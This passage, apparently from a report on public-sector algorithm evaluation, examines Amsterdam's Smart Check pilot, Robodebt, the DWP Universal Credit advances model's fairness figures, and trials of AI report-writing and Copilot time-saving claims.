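The change in bias is harder to explain. The correction may have overshot, or the applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones. Chance could also account for part of it. If the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, a gap of 22% would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged more than 300 of them.

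The comparison with caseworkers is also weaker than it first appears. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the two side by side. Both accounts could be partly true. According to the register entry, an employee checked each flagged application before any investigation, but nobody seems to have screened the whole set independently using the old process. If so, the city was comparing the model in 2023 with caseworkers in earlier years.

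The reporters' own analysis was also limited because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. City staff ran the reporters' tests and returned totals instead. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which broadly matched the city's internal reports.

### Why Amsterdam stopped, and what follows

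Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a model that showed so much bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

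Amsterdam's testing arguably worked. The city chose its measures in advance, tried the model on a limited number of people, and stopped when the results were bad. It also gave outsiders the model and the data they needed to check it. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its model for more than four years.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, draws the opposite conclusion. He says the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still pursued a fundamentally bad idea. In his view, correcting a model for nationality does not protect migrant women, and correcting it for migrant women does not protect those in particular postcodes. He also doubts that a government may legitimately use records of past behaviour to judge what people will do.

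A mathematical argument supports his position. If 30 of 100 applicants in one group have a real problem, and 10 of 100 in another, even a perfect model would flag the groups at different rates. An imperfect model generally can't equalise both the rate of wrongful flags among innocent people and the share of flags that are wrong. But the same arithmetic applies to caseworkers, so it is not a reason to prefer them. The argument also depends on the groups really having different rates of problems, which records of past investigations can't establish.

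Smart Check's error rates were equal across groups on old applications but not on new ones, so a bias test on past data is weak evidence of fairness in live use. The pilot does not rule out a better model, because it was a single test with a badly set threshold. Stopping it did not necessarily make applicants better off, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, described stopping as "a bit like no decision". The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

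The Participation Council's objection doesn't depend on any of these results. Even if a model were accurate and evenly balanced, people could reasonably think it wrong to score every applicant in order to find a few.

### What random checks would show, and their price

A city can correct for missing outcomes by investigating some people at random, whatever their score. Suppose 210 of 1,000 recipients have an irregularity, as Rotterdam's 21% implies. The city investigates the 100 with the highest scores and finds 32 cases. It then investigates 90 of the other 900 at random and finds 18. Each person in the random sample represents ten, so the city can estimate that the model missed about 180 cases and caught roughly 15% of the total.

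Random checks also produce training data without the bias that tips introduce, and they show whether irregularity rates really differ between groups. To reliably detect a difference between a rate of 20% in one group and 25% in another, a city would need to check about 1,100 people in each.

Random checks would have had a modest downside in Rotterdam. If the city had used 200 of its 1,000 yearly investigations for them, it would have found about 20 fewer cases a year and investigated about 20 more people without finding anything. After five years it would have had 1,000 random results, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

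Where problems are rare, random checks put many more people under investigation without cause for each case found. If 3% of Amsterdam's applicants had a problem, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 cases and investigate 970 people who had none. Until 2007, the city did something close to this by visiting every applicant at home. Checking only documents would spare people the visit but miss problems that only a visit can reveal.

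Random selection doesn't fix errors in the investigations. Rotterdam's random checks found irregularities in 24% of 771 people in an earlier round, 31% of 101 people in the 2017 pilot and 16% of about 1,000 in a later one. The later round covered only one part of the city, and investigators may have applied the rules differently between rounds. A city therefore has to run random checks alongside the model's picks, with investigators who don't know which is which, as Rotterdam did in 2017. In the later round, the city set aside 500 of the random cases to test the model and added the rest to the training data, which already contained cases that had come from tips.

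## Robodebt and Universal Credit: watchdogs working from a department's own account

Outsiders learned much about the Dutch fraud models because the cities shared the models or ran tests on request. National watchdogs usually have stronger legal powers than reporters, but they don't always use them to test a system. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported in 2017 that the automated debt system known as Robodebt could calculate debts accurately. The government abandoned it in 2019 because it had no legal basis. In the UK, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits departments for Parliament, has reported on a benefit fraud model since 2022, relying largely on the department's own tests.

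The Australian system, known as Robodebt, used a fixed rule rather than machine learning. The rule spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. The evidence problem is still the same, because the department claimed that its system was accurate and outsiders could check the claim only with records and explanations that the department supplied.

### How averaging created debts

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, calculates them fortnight by fortnight. The tax office holds the pay that employers reported for each person over a longer period, often a whole year. From 2016 an automated system compared the two agencies' records and asked people to explain any discrepancy. If they did not supply their actual fortnightly earnings, it divided the tax office's total by the number of fortnights. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's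 financial regulator, the scheme looked for overpayments going back to 2010–11.

In an invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100 that fortnight. A casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing. Her work ends in January, so she claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year, correctly reports that she earned nothing, and receives $6,500.

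Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 over the year. The system spreads this over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 each. On that income she would have been entitled to only $50 a fortnight, so the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights. It sends her a debt of $5,850, though she owes nothing.

The arithmetic is right, and it would give the right answer for somebody who earned $1,000 every fortnight. But many people on benefits have irregular work, and the Australian Greens complained in *Ombudsman report shows huge flaws remain with automated debt recovery system* (2017) that the system averaged their income anyway. To clear the debt, the worker had to find her payslips, which in 2016 could be from six years earlier.

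### What the departments knew

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which published its *Report* (2023). She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese repeated those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* when she delivered the commission's report.

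The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with the legislation. The 2015 Cabinet proposal nevertheless presented the scheme as needing no new law. Holmes found that this misled Cabinet.

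The departments also commissioned advice that they did not use. Human Services hired the consulting firm PwC in 2017 to review the scheme and paid it more than A$800,000, but never received a final report. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not allow this use of averaging. The department left the opinion in draft, and the scheme ran for another 15 months. Auditors can easily miss unfinished advice, because a department asked for its reports may not hand over drafts.

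Outside rulings had little effect either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. Human Services did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt did not learn of them.

The departments had not tried to measure accuracy, so they knew less about it than about legality. During the 2017 investigation, the Ombudsman's office asked whether Human Services had modelled how many debts would be too high, and the department had not. A simple test would have been to obtain the payslips for a few hundred finished debts and recalculate the amounts.

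### The Ombudsman's 2017 report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) was critical in many respects. In its summary, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017), the office blamed poor planning, testing and communication for problems that had affected the quality of decisions. But the office also examined the system's rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information available to Human Services. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) quoted the office's conclusion that the system "is capable of accurately calculating the debt".

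That conclusion was correct only if the system had complete information. In the invented example, the system would calculate the right debt, zero, if the worker entered her earnings for each fortnight. If she could not, or never saw the letter, it would produce a false debt of $5,850. The Ombudsman had not established how often the system had complete information.

Accounts of the Ombudsman's report often left out the condition. iTnews' *Ombudsman finds DHS 'deficient' in Centrelink data matching* reported that the "underlying technology is working properly". The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) gave more weight to the finding that officials had known averaging was risky. Ministers cited the report, which was critical, as confirmation that the system calculated debts accurately.

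The Ombudsman's report did not settle whether averaging was lawful. Holmes found that both departments had misled the Ombudsman's office during the investigation. The office also let Human Services comment on the draft and adopted some of the wording it proposed. Letting a department correct factual errors is normal practice, and the Met had the same opportunity with Fussey and Murray's report, but it is riskier when the department also supplied most of the facts. Holmes recommended that department heads be legally required to help with the Ombudsman's investigations.

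The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office identified the central change more clearly than the coverage had, writing in a paper that the new system differed from the old one partly in the quality of information the department was prepared to base decisions on. Yet the office's follow-up investigation in April 2019 still examined how far the department had carried out the 2017 recommendations, and found "significant progress" (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). Seven months later the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) discusses the Ombudsman among the checks that did not or could not stop the scheme.

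By then the scheme was large. In its response to the commission, the Australian Government cited 681,292 reviews in one version of the programme that began in early 2017. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021, put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this, which it agreed to refund, and it paid A$112 million in compensation under the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

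### What the UK's advances model saves

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they later repay. Some people use false details to get advances. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model, trained on past claims, to score requests for fraud risk. The department pauses payment of high-scoring requests until a caseworker has reviewed them.

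The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives DWP's estimate that the model saved £4.4 million in three years. DWP does not know what the model cost, because it cannot separate that from its other spending on data analytics. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* puts the wider analytics budget at around £70 million over three years, but that money also paid for other tools, so the two figures don't give the model's rate of return. Nobody outside DWP can say whether the model has paid for itself, and according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, DWP did not say that it had when a reporter asked.

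Peter Schofield, DWP's top official, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model, which saved less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is roughly £600 to £700 a request, close to the average advance of about £570, so DWP seems to count the full value of each rejected advance as saved. This overstates the saving if some of the rejected applicants were honest or would have repaid the money. It could also understate the saving, because the model may deter people from making dishonest requests.

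DWP's published fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), claims a much larger effect, that the model contributed to more than halving advances fraud. DWP estimated this fraud at £20–85 million in 2021–22 and £0–60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap so much that fraud could have fallen a lot or not at all. DWP infers them from its wider fraud statistics and has no programme of random checks to measure advances fraud directly. Even if the fall was real, the model's direct savings of about £1.5 million a year could explain only a small part of it. Schofield credited the fall to DWP's controls as a whole.

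### Three times better than what?

DWP says the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraudulent requests, and the NAO repeated the figure. According to DWP's annex, caseworkers review a random sample of low-risk requests, which DWP combines "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones. DWP finds that fraud is 2.9 times as common among the model's referrals as in the combined sample.

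If half of the combined sample were high-risk requests, their refusal rate could be at most twice that of the whole sample. For example, if caseworkers refused 20% of high-risk requests and no low-risk ones, the combined refusal rate would be 10% and the score would be exactly 2. The figure of 2.9 makes sense only if DWP weighted the sample to resemble all requests or took the same fraction of each group. Either method would be reasonable, but the annex does not specify which one DWP used.

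The model's precision is also missing. DWP's upper estimate puts fraud and error at £60 million out of £800 million in advances, or 7.5%. If the same share of requests were fraudulent, 2.9 times that would be about 22%, so nearly four in five of the people referred would have made a legitimate request. If fraud were rarer, that proportion would be higher. Neither the assessment nor Schofield's letter gives the number of referrals, which would show the actual proportion.

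The design has strengths. Caseworkers do not see the risk score and are not told whether the model made the referral, much as in Rotterdam's 2017 pilot. The sample of low-risk requests also lets DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses, a figure most fraud detection offices lack.

### What DWP disclosed about fairness, and when

According to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, a National Audit Office (NAO) report of July 2022 was the first public confirmation of the model, after DWP had refused several freedom of information requests. In 2023 the NAO reported that DWP's ability to test for unfair effects was "currently limited", according to Tech Monitor. The tests so far had been largely inconclusive, though they had found some evidence of bias against older claimants in some of the models.

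DWP promised to report annually on the effects of its analytics. Ahead of the department's 2024 accounts, a minister told MPs that bias screening "has not identified any areas of concern", according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. The accounts said that a new fairness analysis raised no immediate concerns, but DWP did not publish the analysis.

In late 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained that analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP's summary was compatible with the analysis because DWP was relying on caseworkers to correct the model, but a reader of the accounts would not have known about the disparities.

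The Public Accounts Committee asked DWP in January 2025 to share the results. DWP briefed the committee in private in June and published a new assessment in July. The assessment compares how often the model referred each group with how often caseworkers then refused the advance. In the table, a figure of 2 means twice the rate of the comparison group. That group is people aged 35 to 44 for the age rows, and UK nationals, single claimants and people reporting no illness for the other rows. The last column multiplies the first two to give the relative chance that a request was referred and then refused.

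| Group | Referred by the model | Referral led to a refusal | Referred and refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| People reporting an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The figure of 49 is striking but applies to few people, since claimants over 65 made only 0.1% of the requests. The disparity for people aged 55 to 65 matters more. The model referred them nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and those referrals were much less likely to be right.

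Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be right as referrals of UK nationals. But the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so an honest non-UK national was also more than twice as likely to have to produce extra evidence. This model would fail by the measure Amsterdam chose, which was the share of each group wrongly flagged.

DWP rated the results for couples and for people reporting an illness as "good" because both of their figures were below 1. This is a weak standard, because the model referred couples nearly as often as single people, although couples' referrals were only a quarter as likely to end in a refusal. It therefore took about four times as many referrals to catch one fraudulent request from a couple as from a single person. Like DWP, the NAO described only older claimants and non-UK nationals as over-referred.

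The assessment also covers only age, one of the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects. DWP asks about others in an optional questionnaire, and fewer than 70% of the people the model referred gave usable answers. DWP is right to worry that those who answer may differ from those who don't. But an earlier letter from Schofield said that DWP was using three protected characteristics and would add more, so its published testing has become narrower. The analysis treats a referral as "correct" if a caseworker refused it, so it counts any honest people refused for poor paperwork as fraudsters.

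DWP promised to retrain the model. It concluded that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination and that it could reasonably keep using it.

### Secrecy and the human decision

DWP's two main replies to its critics are that a member of staff makes every decision and that publishing more would help fraudsters.

The first reply is stronger here than it was for police searches, where inspectors found officers relying too heavily on the software, because DWP's caseworkers don't see the score. But whatever the caseworker decides, an honest applicant who is referred still has to find evidence while waiting for money to live on. The median delay for people whose advance DWP approved was one day, but that figure doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. DWP also hasn't published a check of how often caseworkers refuse honest people.

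The second reply is reasonable for some information, because a fraudster who knew the model's inputs and threshold could adjust a false claim to score below the threshold. A minister made this argument in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, saying that DWP could not reveal all the methods it used to detect fraud.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for error rates. A fraudster might learn from the 2025 assessment that couples attract slightly fewer referrals, but would have trouble using that. DWP withheld the 2024 results because it thought publication would undermine the model, then published similar figures a year later and kept the model running. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says DWP also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

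A department's reasons for keeping information from the public do not justify keeping it from an auditor. DWP gave the National Audit Office (NAO) confidential papers about its models. When somebody asked for them in 2023, the NAO refused in *DWP use of AI to prevent fraud* (2023), saying that their release would encourage departments to hand over as little as possible. This is a fair argument for confidential access, but the public then has to rely on what the auditor does with the papers.

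### What each watchdog tested

Both watchdogs could legally demand documents, although the NAO wrote in its 2023 letter that the bodies it audits regularly challenge its access rights. In practice, the two watchdogs drew their evidence from similar sources.

| | Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017 | National Audit Office, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What it examined | Complaints, the system's rules, planning and communication | DWP's documents and figures, interviews, two site visits |
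| What it did not measure | How many finished debts were wrong | The model's accuracy or fairness, from individual claims |
| What it took from the department | That the debts were accurate on the information held | The savings, the threefold advantage, the fairness results |

The NAO was more careful than the Ombudsman about who was making each claim. It attributed the savings to DWP and reported that the cost was unknown and that DWP had managed to do little of the fairness testing. It also interviewed four outside groups, including the Public Law Project. Nothing suggests that DWP misled it, and a delayed advance is a far smaller harm than a false debt. But it concluded overall that DWP's measures against fraud, including data analytics, "are generating savings", and a minister could quote that as easily as Australian ministers quoted the Ombudsman.

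The NAO could have gone further without building anything, because DWP already holds caseworkers' decisions on a random sample of requests. The NAO could ask for those records, recalculate the 2.9 figure, and have other caseworkers decide some of the same requests again.

DWP's own account of its controls may soon matter even more. The National Audit Office (NAO) has qualified DWP's financial accounts for 38 years in a row because of fraud and error. In its *Report on Accounts* (2026), the NAO says it may raise the level of error it tolerates above 1%, depending on whether DWP's controls are as good as can reasonably be expected. It is using Universal Credit as a test case. It started from DWP's documented assessment of those controls and says it will examine the evidence behind that assessment. The report does not mention machine learning.

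Another watchdog, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), has already relied on this chain of evidence. It protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK, and it investigated whether the model disadvantaged them. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that it closed the inquiry in August, having relied on a classified briefing, DWP's fairness assessment and transparency record, and reports by the NAO and the data protection regulator. Its main assurance was that the model does not use nationality. Amsterdam's model also left nationality out but still flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. The IMA concluded that European citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage, although the fairness assessment it cites found that non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be referred. That figure covers all foreign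 nationals, so it does not prove the IMA wrong about Europeans, but the IMA's summary gives no separate figure for them.

### The next model

In October 2026 an MP asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This may be accurate, since the advances model sends requests for advances to caseworkers, not claims to investigators. DWP gave none of the rates, although it had published some of them for age the year before. Instead it cited a fall in benefit fraud from 3.0% to 2.2% as proof of strong controls. DWP measures fraud by sampling claims at random, so the evidence for this fall is better than for most internal metrics,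 but it does not show which controls caused the fall.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff again making every decision. Until now DWP has chosen these claims with simple rules, plus some at random. In 2024–25, 20% of the reviewed claims were incorrect, compared with 24% in the random sample DWP uses for its fraud statistics, so on those figures targeting did worse than chance. DWP says the two cannot be compared, because the random sample counts errors as small as 10p while the reviews look for larger ones. In its equality analysis, DWP says targeting finds errors in about 12 percentage points more claims.

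A blind trial like Rotterdam's 2017 pilot could avoid that dispute. DWP would need to add a third group of claims, chosen by the existing rules, and count errors in the same way for all three. If the NAO held the list showing which method selected each claim until the reviews were finished, it could report its own result.

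## AI report writing and office assistants: self-reported time savings

DWP has also tried AI with its own office staff, and mostly asked them how much time it saved. Many public bodies now buy generative AI, which drafts and summarises text, in the hope of freeing staff for other work. Most of the published figures for time saved are users' own estimates, though time should be easier to measure than crime or fraud. Computers record when somebody opens a document and when they finish it. In a randomised trial of an AI tool for writing police reports, about half the officers who had the tool said it saved them time, but the records of their reports showed no clear saving.

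### Draft One and the 82% claim

Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and the officer enters a few details such as the type of crime and whether anyone was arrested. A language model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4, then drafts the report's narrative. The officer has to fill in missing details, edit the text and confirm that it is accurate.

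When Axon launched its AI report-writing tool, Police Magazine quoted a sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, whose force was testing it and had "seen an 82% decrease in time spent writing reports". In Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, said he suspected the number was "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates. Axon later advertised time savings of 50% or more, and 67% in Fort Collins.

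Other early users counted only the time the software took to write a draft, leaving out the time an officer still needs to read it, correct it and complete the rest of the report. An Oklahoma City sergeant told Fortune (2024) that the tool had produced in eight seconds a report that would have taken him 30 to 45 minutes. An officer in Lafayette, Indiana, quoted by Axon (2025), made a similar comparison and spoke of gaining an hour or two in a 12-hour shift.

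### The Manchester trial

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested whether the AI report-writing tool Draft One saves police officers time in Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, and registered their method in advance. For each of 755 reports, they measured the time between the officer opening it and submitting it for review. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

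The sizes of effect the trial can rule out depend on how the researchers handled very long reports. The ranges below are based on their published margins of error.

| Reports analysed | Typical time without the tool | Estimated effect of the tool | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755, in minutes | 111 minutes | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 minutes |
| All 755, on a percentage scale | 43 minutes | −2% | −20% to +20% |
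| Without the longest 5% | 47 minutes | +3 minutes | −4 to +10 minutes |
| Under four hours | 51 minutes | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 minutes |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | 0 minutes | −3 to +4 minutes |

The first row is the preregistered main analysis. On its own it could not refute the vendor's claim, because an 82% cut would be 91 minutes, which is inside the range. The researchers had planned for report times with a standard deviation of 47 minutes, but the actual figure was more than ten times that, probably because officers left some reports open for many hours. The percentage scale gives those reports much less weight, and on that scale the trial rules out savings of 82% or 50%, but not savings of up to about a fifth. The last three rows look more precise, but dropping reports because they took a long time could also hide an effect on long reports.

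Adams and colleagues suggest that the narrative may be too small a part of report writing for faster drafting to save much time overall. Officers also enter details of every victim, witness, suspect and item of property, and many already use templates for common offences. If a report takes 30 minutes of data entry and 20 minutes of narrative, a tool that halves the narrative time saves 20% of the total. Axon's 50% figure could therefore be right for the narrative and still be consistent with the Manchester results. A police chief who wants to free officers for patrol needs the figure for the whole report.

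The trial covered only willing officers in one department. New shift commanders took over as it began, and a police shooting took up much of the department's effort in the last week. Matt Barter, one of the researchers, was a lieutenant in the department, so the evaluation was not fully independent. But the study had no outside funding, and Adams had expected the tool to save time.

### Later tests of police tools

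Axon's controlled test of Draft One measured report quality, not speed. According to Axon, 24 outside experts each reviewed ten narratives without knowing which ones the tool had drafted. The company reported that the Draft One narratives had better terminology and coherence than the others, with similar completeness and neutrality.

A later study by Adams and others was less favourable. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes AI-drafted police reports, 92 police supervisors rated a set of 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with the tool. The supervisors could not tell which reports were drafted with the tool, and they rated those reports no better overall and significantly worse for accuracy. If there were no real difference in accuracy ratings, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 3.8% of the time, which is modest evidence given that the researchers tested five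 qualities. The ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors, not whether they matched the video.

Police forces have also reported disappointing results from such tools. According to the digital rights group EFF, police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months, and their deputy chief said that the time officers spent reviewing drafts had reduced the savings. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) examined a different tool, which Hertfordshire police in England used to turn video interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. According to Adams's account of the study, the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* adds that the statements were harder to read than those officers wrote, and that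 the tool sometimes invented material.

Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes an Indiana officer who said that Form One, a simpler Axon tool that fills in names and addresses, had turned a 30-second form into a three-minute one. Without timestamps, this complaint is also a testimonial and deserves the same caution as praise.

Draft One also makes outside checking harder because, according to EFF, the original draft disappears when an officer closes the window. A researcher can time the report but cannot see how much the officer corrected, or whether the officer saved time by not checking it.

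### Why people misjudge the time they save

*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of officers after the Manchester trial, in which 48% of those who had used the tool said it saved them time. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams said that these officers were wrong and blamed confirmation bias. That goes a little too far, because the trial measured an average, so some officers could have been faster and others slower, and small savings were within its margin of error.

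In the survey, officers with and without the tool gave similar ratings of its usefulness and its effect on speed. If opinions barely change with experience, they probably reflect what people expected.

To estimate time saved, users have to guess how long a task would have taken without the assistant, and they may forget to count the minutes they spent rewording a request or checking the answer. Work that takes less effort can also feel shorter. DWP found that many users of its AI assistant felt less mental strain, which is a benefit but not the same as saving time. Users who hope to keep the tool also have a reason to give a high estimate.

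### The UK government's 26 minutes

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds an AI assistant to programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. From October to December 2024, 20,000 UK government staff in 12 organisations tried it. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that they each saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year.

The figure comes from a survey that 7,115 people answered. They chose a band for their average daily saving, from under five minutes to over an hour. Analysts used the midpoint of each band and cautiously counted anything over an hour as 60 minutes. There was no comparison group.

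Respondents probably used Copilot more than non-respondents. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, but in any given month about 20% of licence holders did not use it. If the roughly 13,000 non-respondents saved half as much time as respondents, the average saving would fall from 26 minutes to under 18.

Later accounts of the figure mostly left out these weaknesses. In a statement published by UK Parliament (2025), a minister said the experiment had used a "robust methodology". Microsoft converted the minutes into nearly two weeks a year per person, and its *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI* promoted the findings as an "Independent Evaluation". The experiment was independent of Microsoft, but the government judged its own trial by asking its own staff.

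### Diaries and observed tasks at Business and Trade

The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 licences in the same trial and gave about 30% of them to randomly chosen staff. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), relied mainly on 300 diaries in which users recorded each task they did with Copilot over a week and estimated how long it would have taken without it.

The evaluators then made a correction that the cross-government survey had not. If a user discarded Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. Their averages for each kind of task imply that the 300 diarists saved about 1,400 hours before these corrections and about 600 afterwards, excluding spelling and grammar checks. The corrected figure is around 24 minutes a day each, close to the 26 in the cross-government survey. This is weak confirmation,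 because both figures depend on users' guesses. The correction may also be too harsh on some extra tasks, since it can be useful to have a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up.

To check the diaries, the evaluators watched 11 people do set tasks, with two or three people in each group. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked the results out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
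|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Copilot users summarised reports in less than a third of the time and more accurately, which suggests a real gain on that task. They made slides faster but with many more errors. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis, although diarists had reported saving 36 minutes a task even after the corrections. The department concluded that bias had only a small effect on the diaries, but this is hard to defend because the observed sessions contradicted the diaries on two of the four tasks. So few people were observed that differences in skill could explain any of these gaps.

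The department did not find "robust evidence" that the time savings were raising productivity. It added that this had not been a key aim and that it had collected little data on productivity, so the finding does not show that productivity stayed the same.

### DWP's comparison with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on these studies by surveying 2,535 staff without licences alongside 1,716 users. Its main finding is that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

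The evaluation also gives a saving for each of eight tasks, from 9 minutes a day on meeting notes to 26 on searching for information. These savings average 19.4 minutes, which suggests that the headline figure is the average saving per task, not the total. They add up to 155 minutes, about a third of a working day, which is implausible because only 30% of users in the same survey said they saved more than an hour. DWP's estimate includes 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, a task that took longer with Copilot according to the Business and Trade diaries.

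The estimated saving also depends heavily on whether the analysis adjusts for staff's interest in AI. It was 19 minutes with that adjustment and 10 to 12 without it. DWP argues that keen staff would spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a simple comparison understates the benefit. That is possible, and the department chose its main model before collecting data. But it asked staff how interested they had been in Copilot only after they had used it for months, so their answers may reflect how well it had worked for them.

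### Volunteers

DWP gave licences to the first people who asked for one or were nominated by colleagues. Volunteers are more likely than other staff to have work that suits the tool, put up with its faults and teach themselves to use it. The gains they report may not appear when a department gives everyone a licence.

At the Department for Business and Trade, randomly chosen staff made up about 30% of licence holders but only 18% of those who returned diaries, so volunteers were roughly twice as likely to respond. Among respondents, the two groups were about equally satisfied, which is some evidence that enthusiasm did not drive the results. But the randomly chosen staff who returned diaries were probably keener than those who did not.

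Manchester's officers were also willing participants, but the researchers assigned them to groups at random, so keenness could not explain a difference between the two groups. The government could have done the same with Copilot by giving a random half of the volunteers their licences three months after the rest.

### From minutes to output

The cross-government evaluators could not establish what staff did with the time they saved. In DWP's survey, 89% of those who saved time said they used it for other work. Some Business and Trade staff used it for training or a lunchtime walk, which may benefit them but does not increase their output.

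Even if staff spend the saved time on other work, their office may not produce more. A caseworker who saves 26 minutes a day, about 6% of the day, won't decide 6% more claims if most of her claims are waiting for documents from claimants. The saved minutes may also be scattered through the day in pieces too short to start anything else. And if the assistant makes it easier to write long documents, colleagues have to spend time reading them. To find out whether output rises, a department would have to count finished work, such as correct decisions per caseworker, in teams randomly assigned to work with or without the tool.

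Saving time on a report can also cause problems later. Adams argues that officers remember an incident better if they write the report themselves, which matters when they testify a year afterwards. None of the timing studies measured this effect on memory.

Studies outside government desk work have found that AI tools can either save time or add to it. In a 2025 study, they slowed experienced software developers by 19%. In a 2026 study that the ACLU cites, tools that write up doctors' appointments saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time, or nearly 3%, but did not reduce after-hours work. A 3% saving could still justify a cheap licence, but the Business and Trade report left out value for money because the department was still assessing it.

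### Evaluations of tools that have since changed

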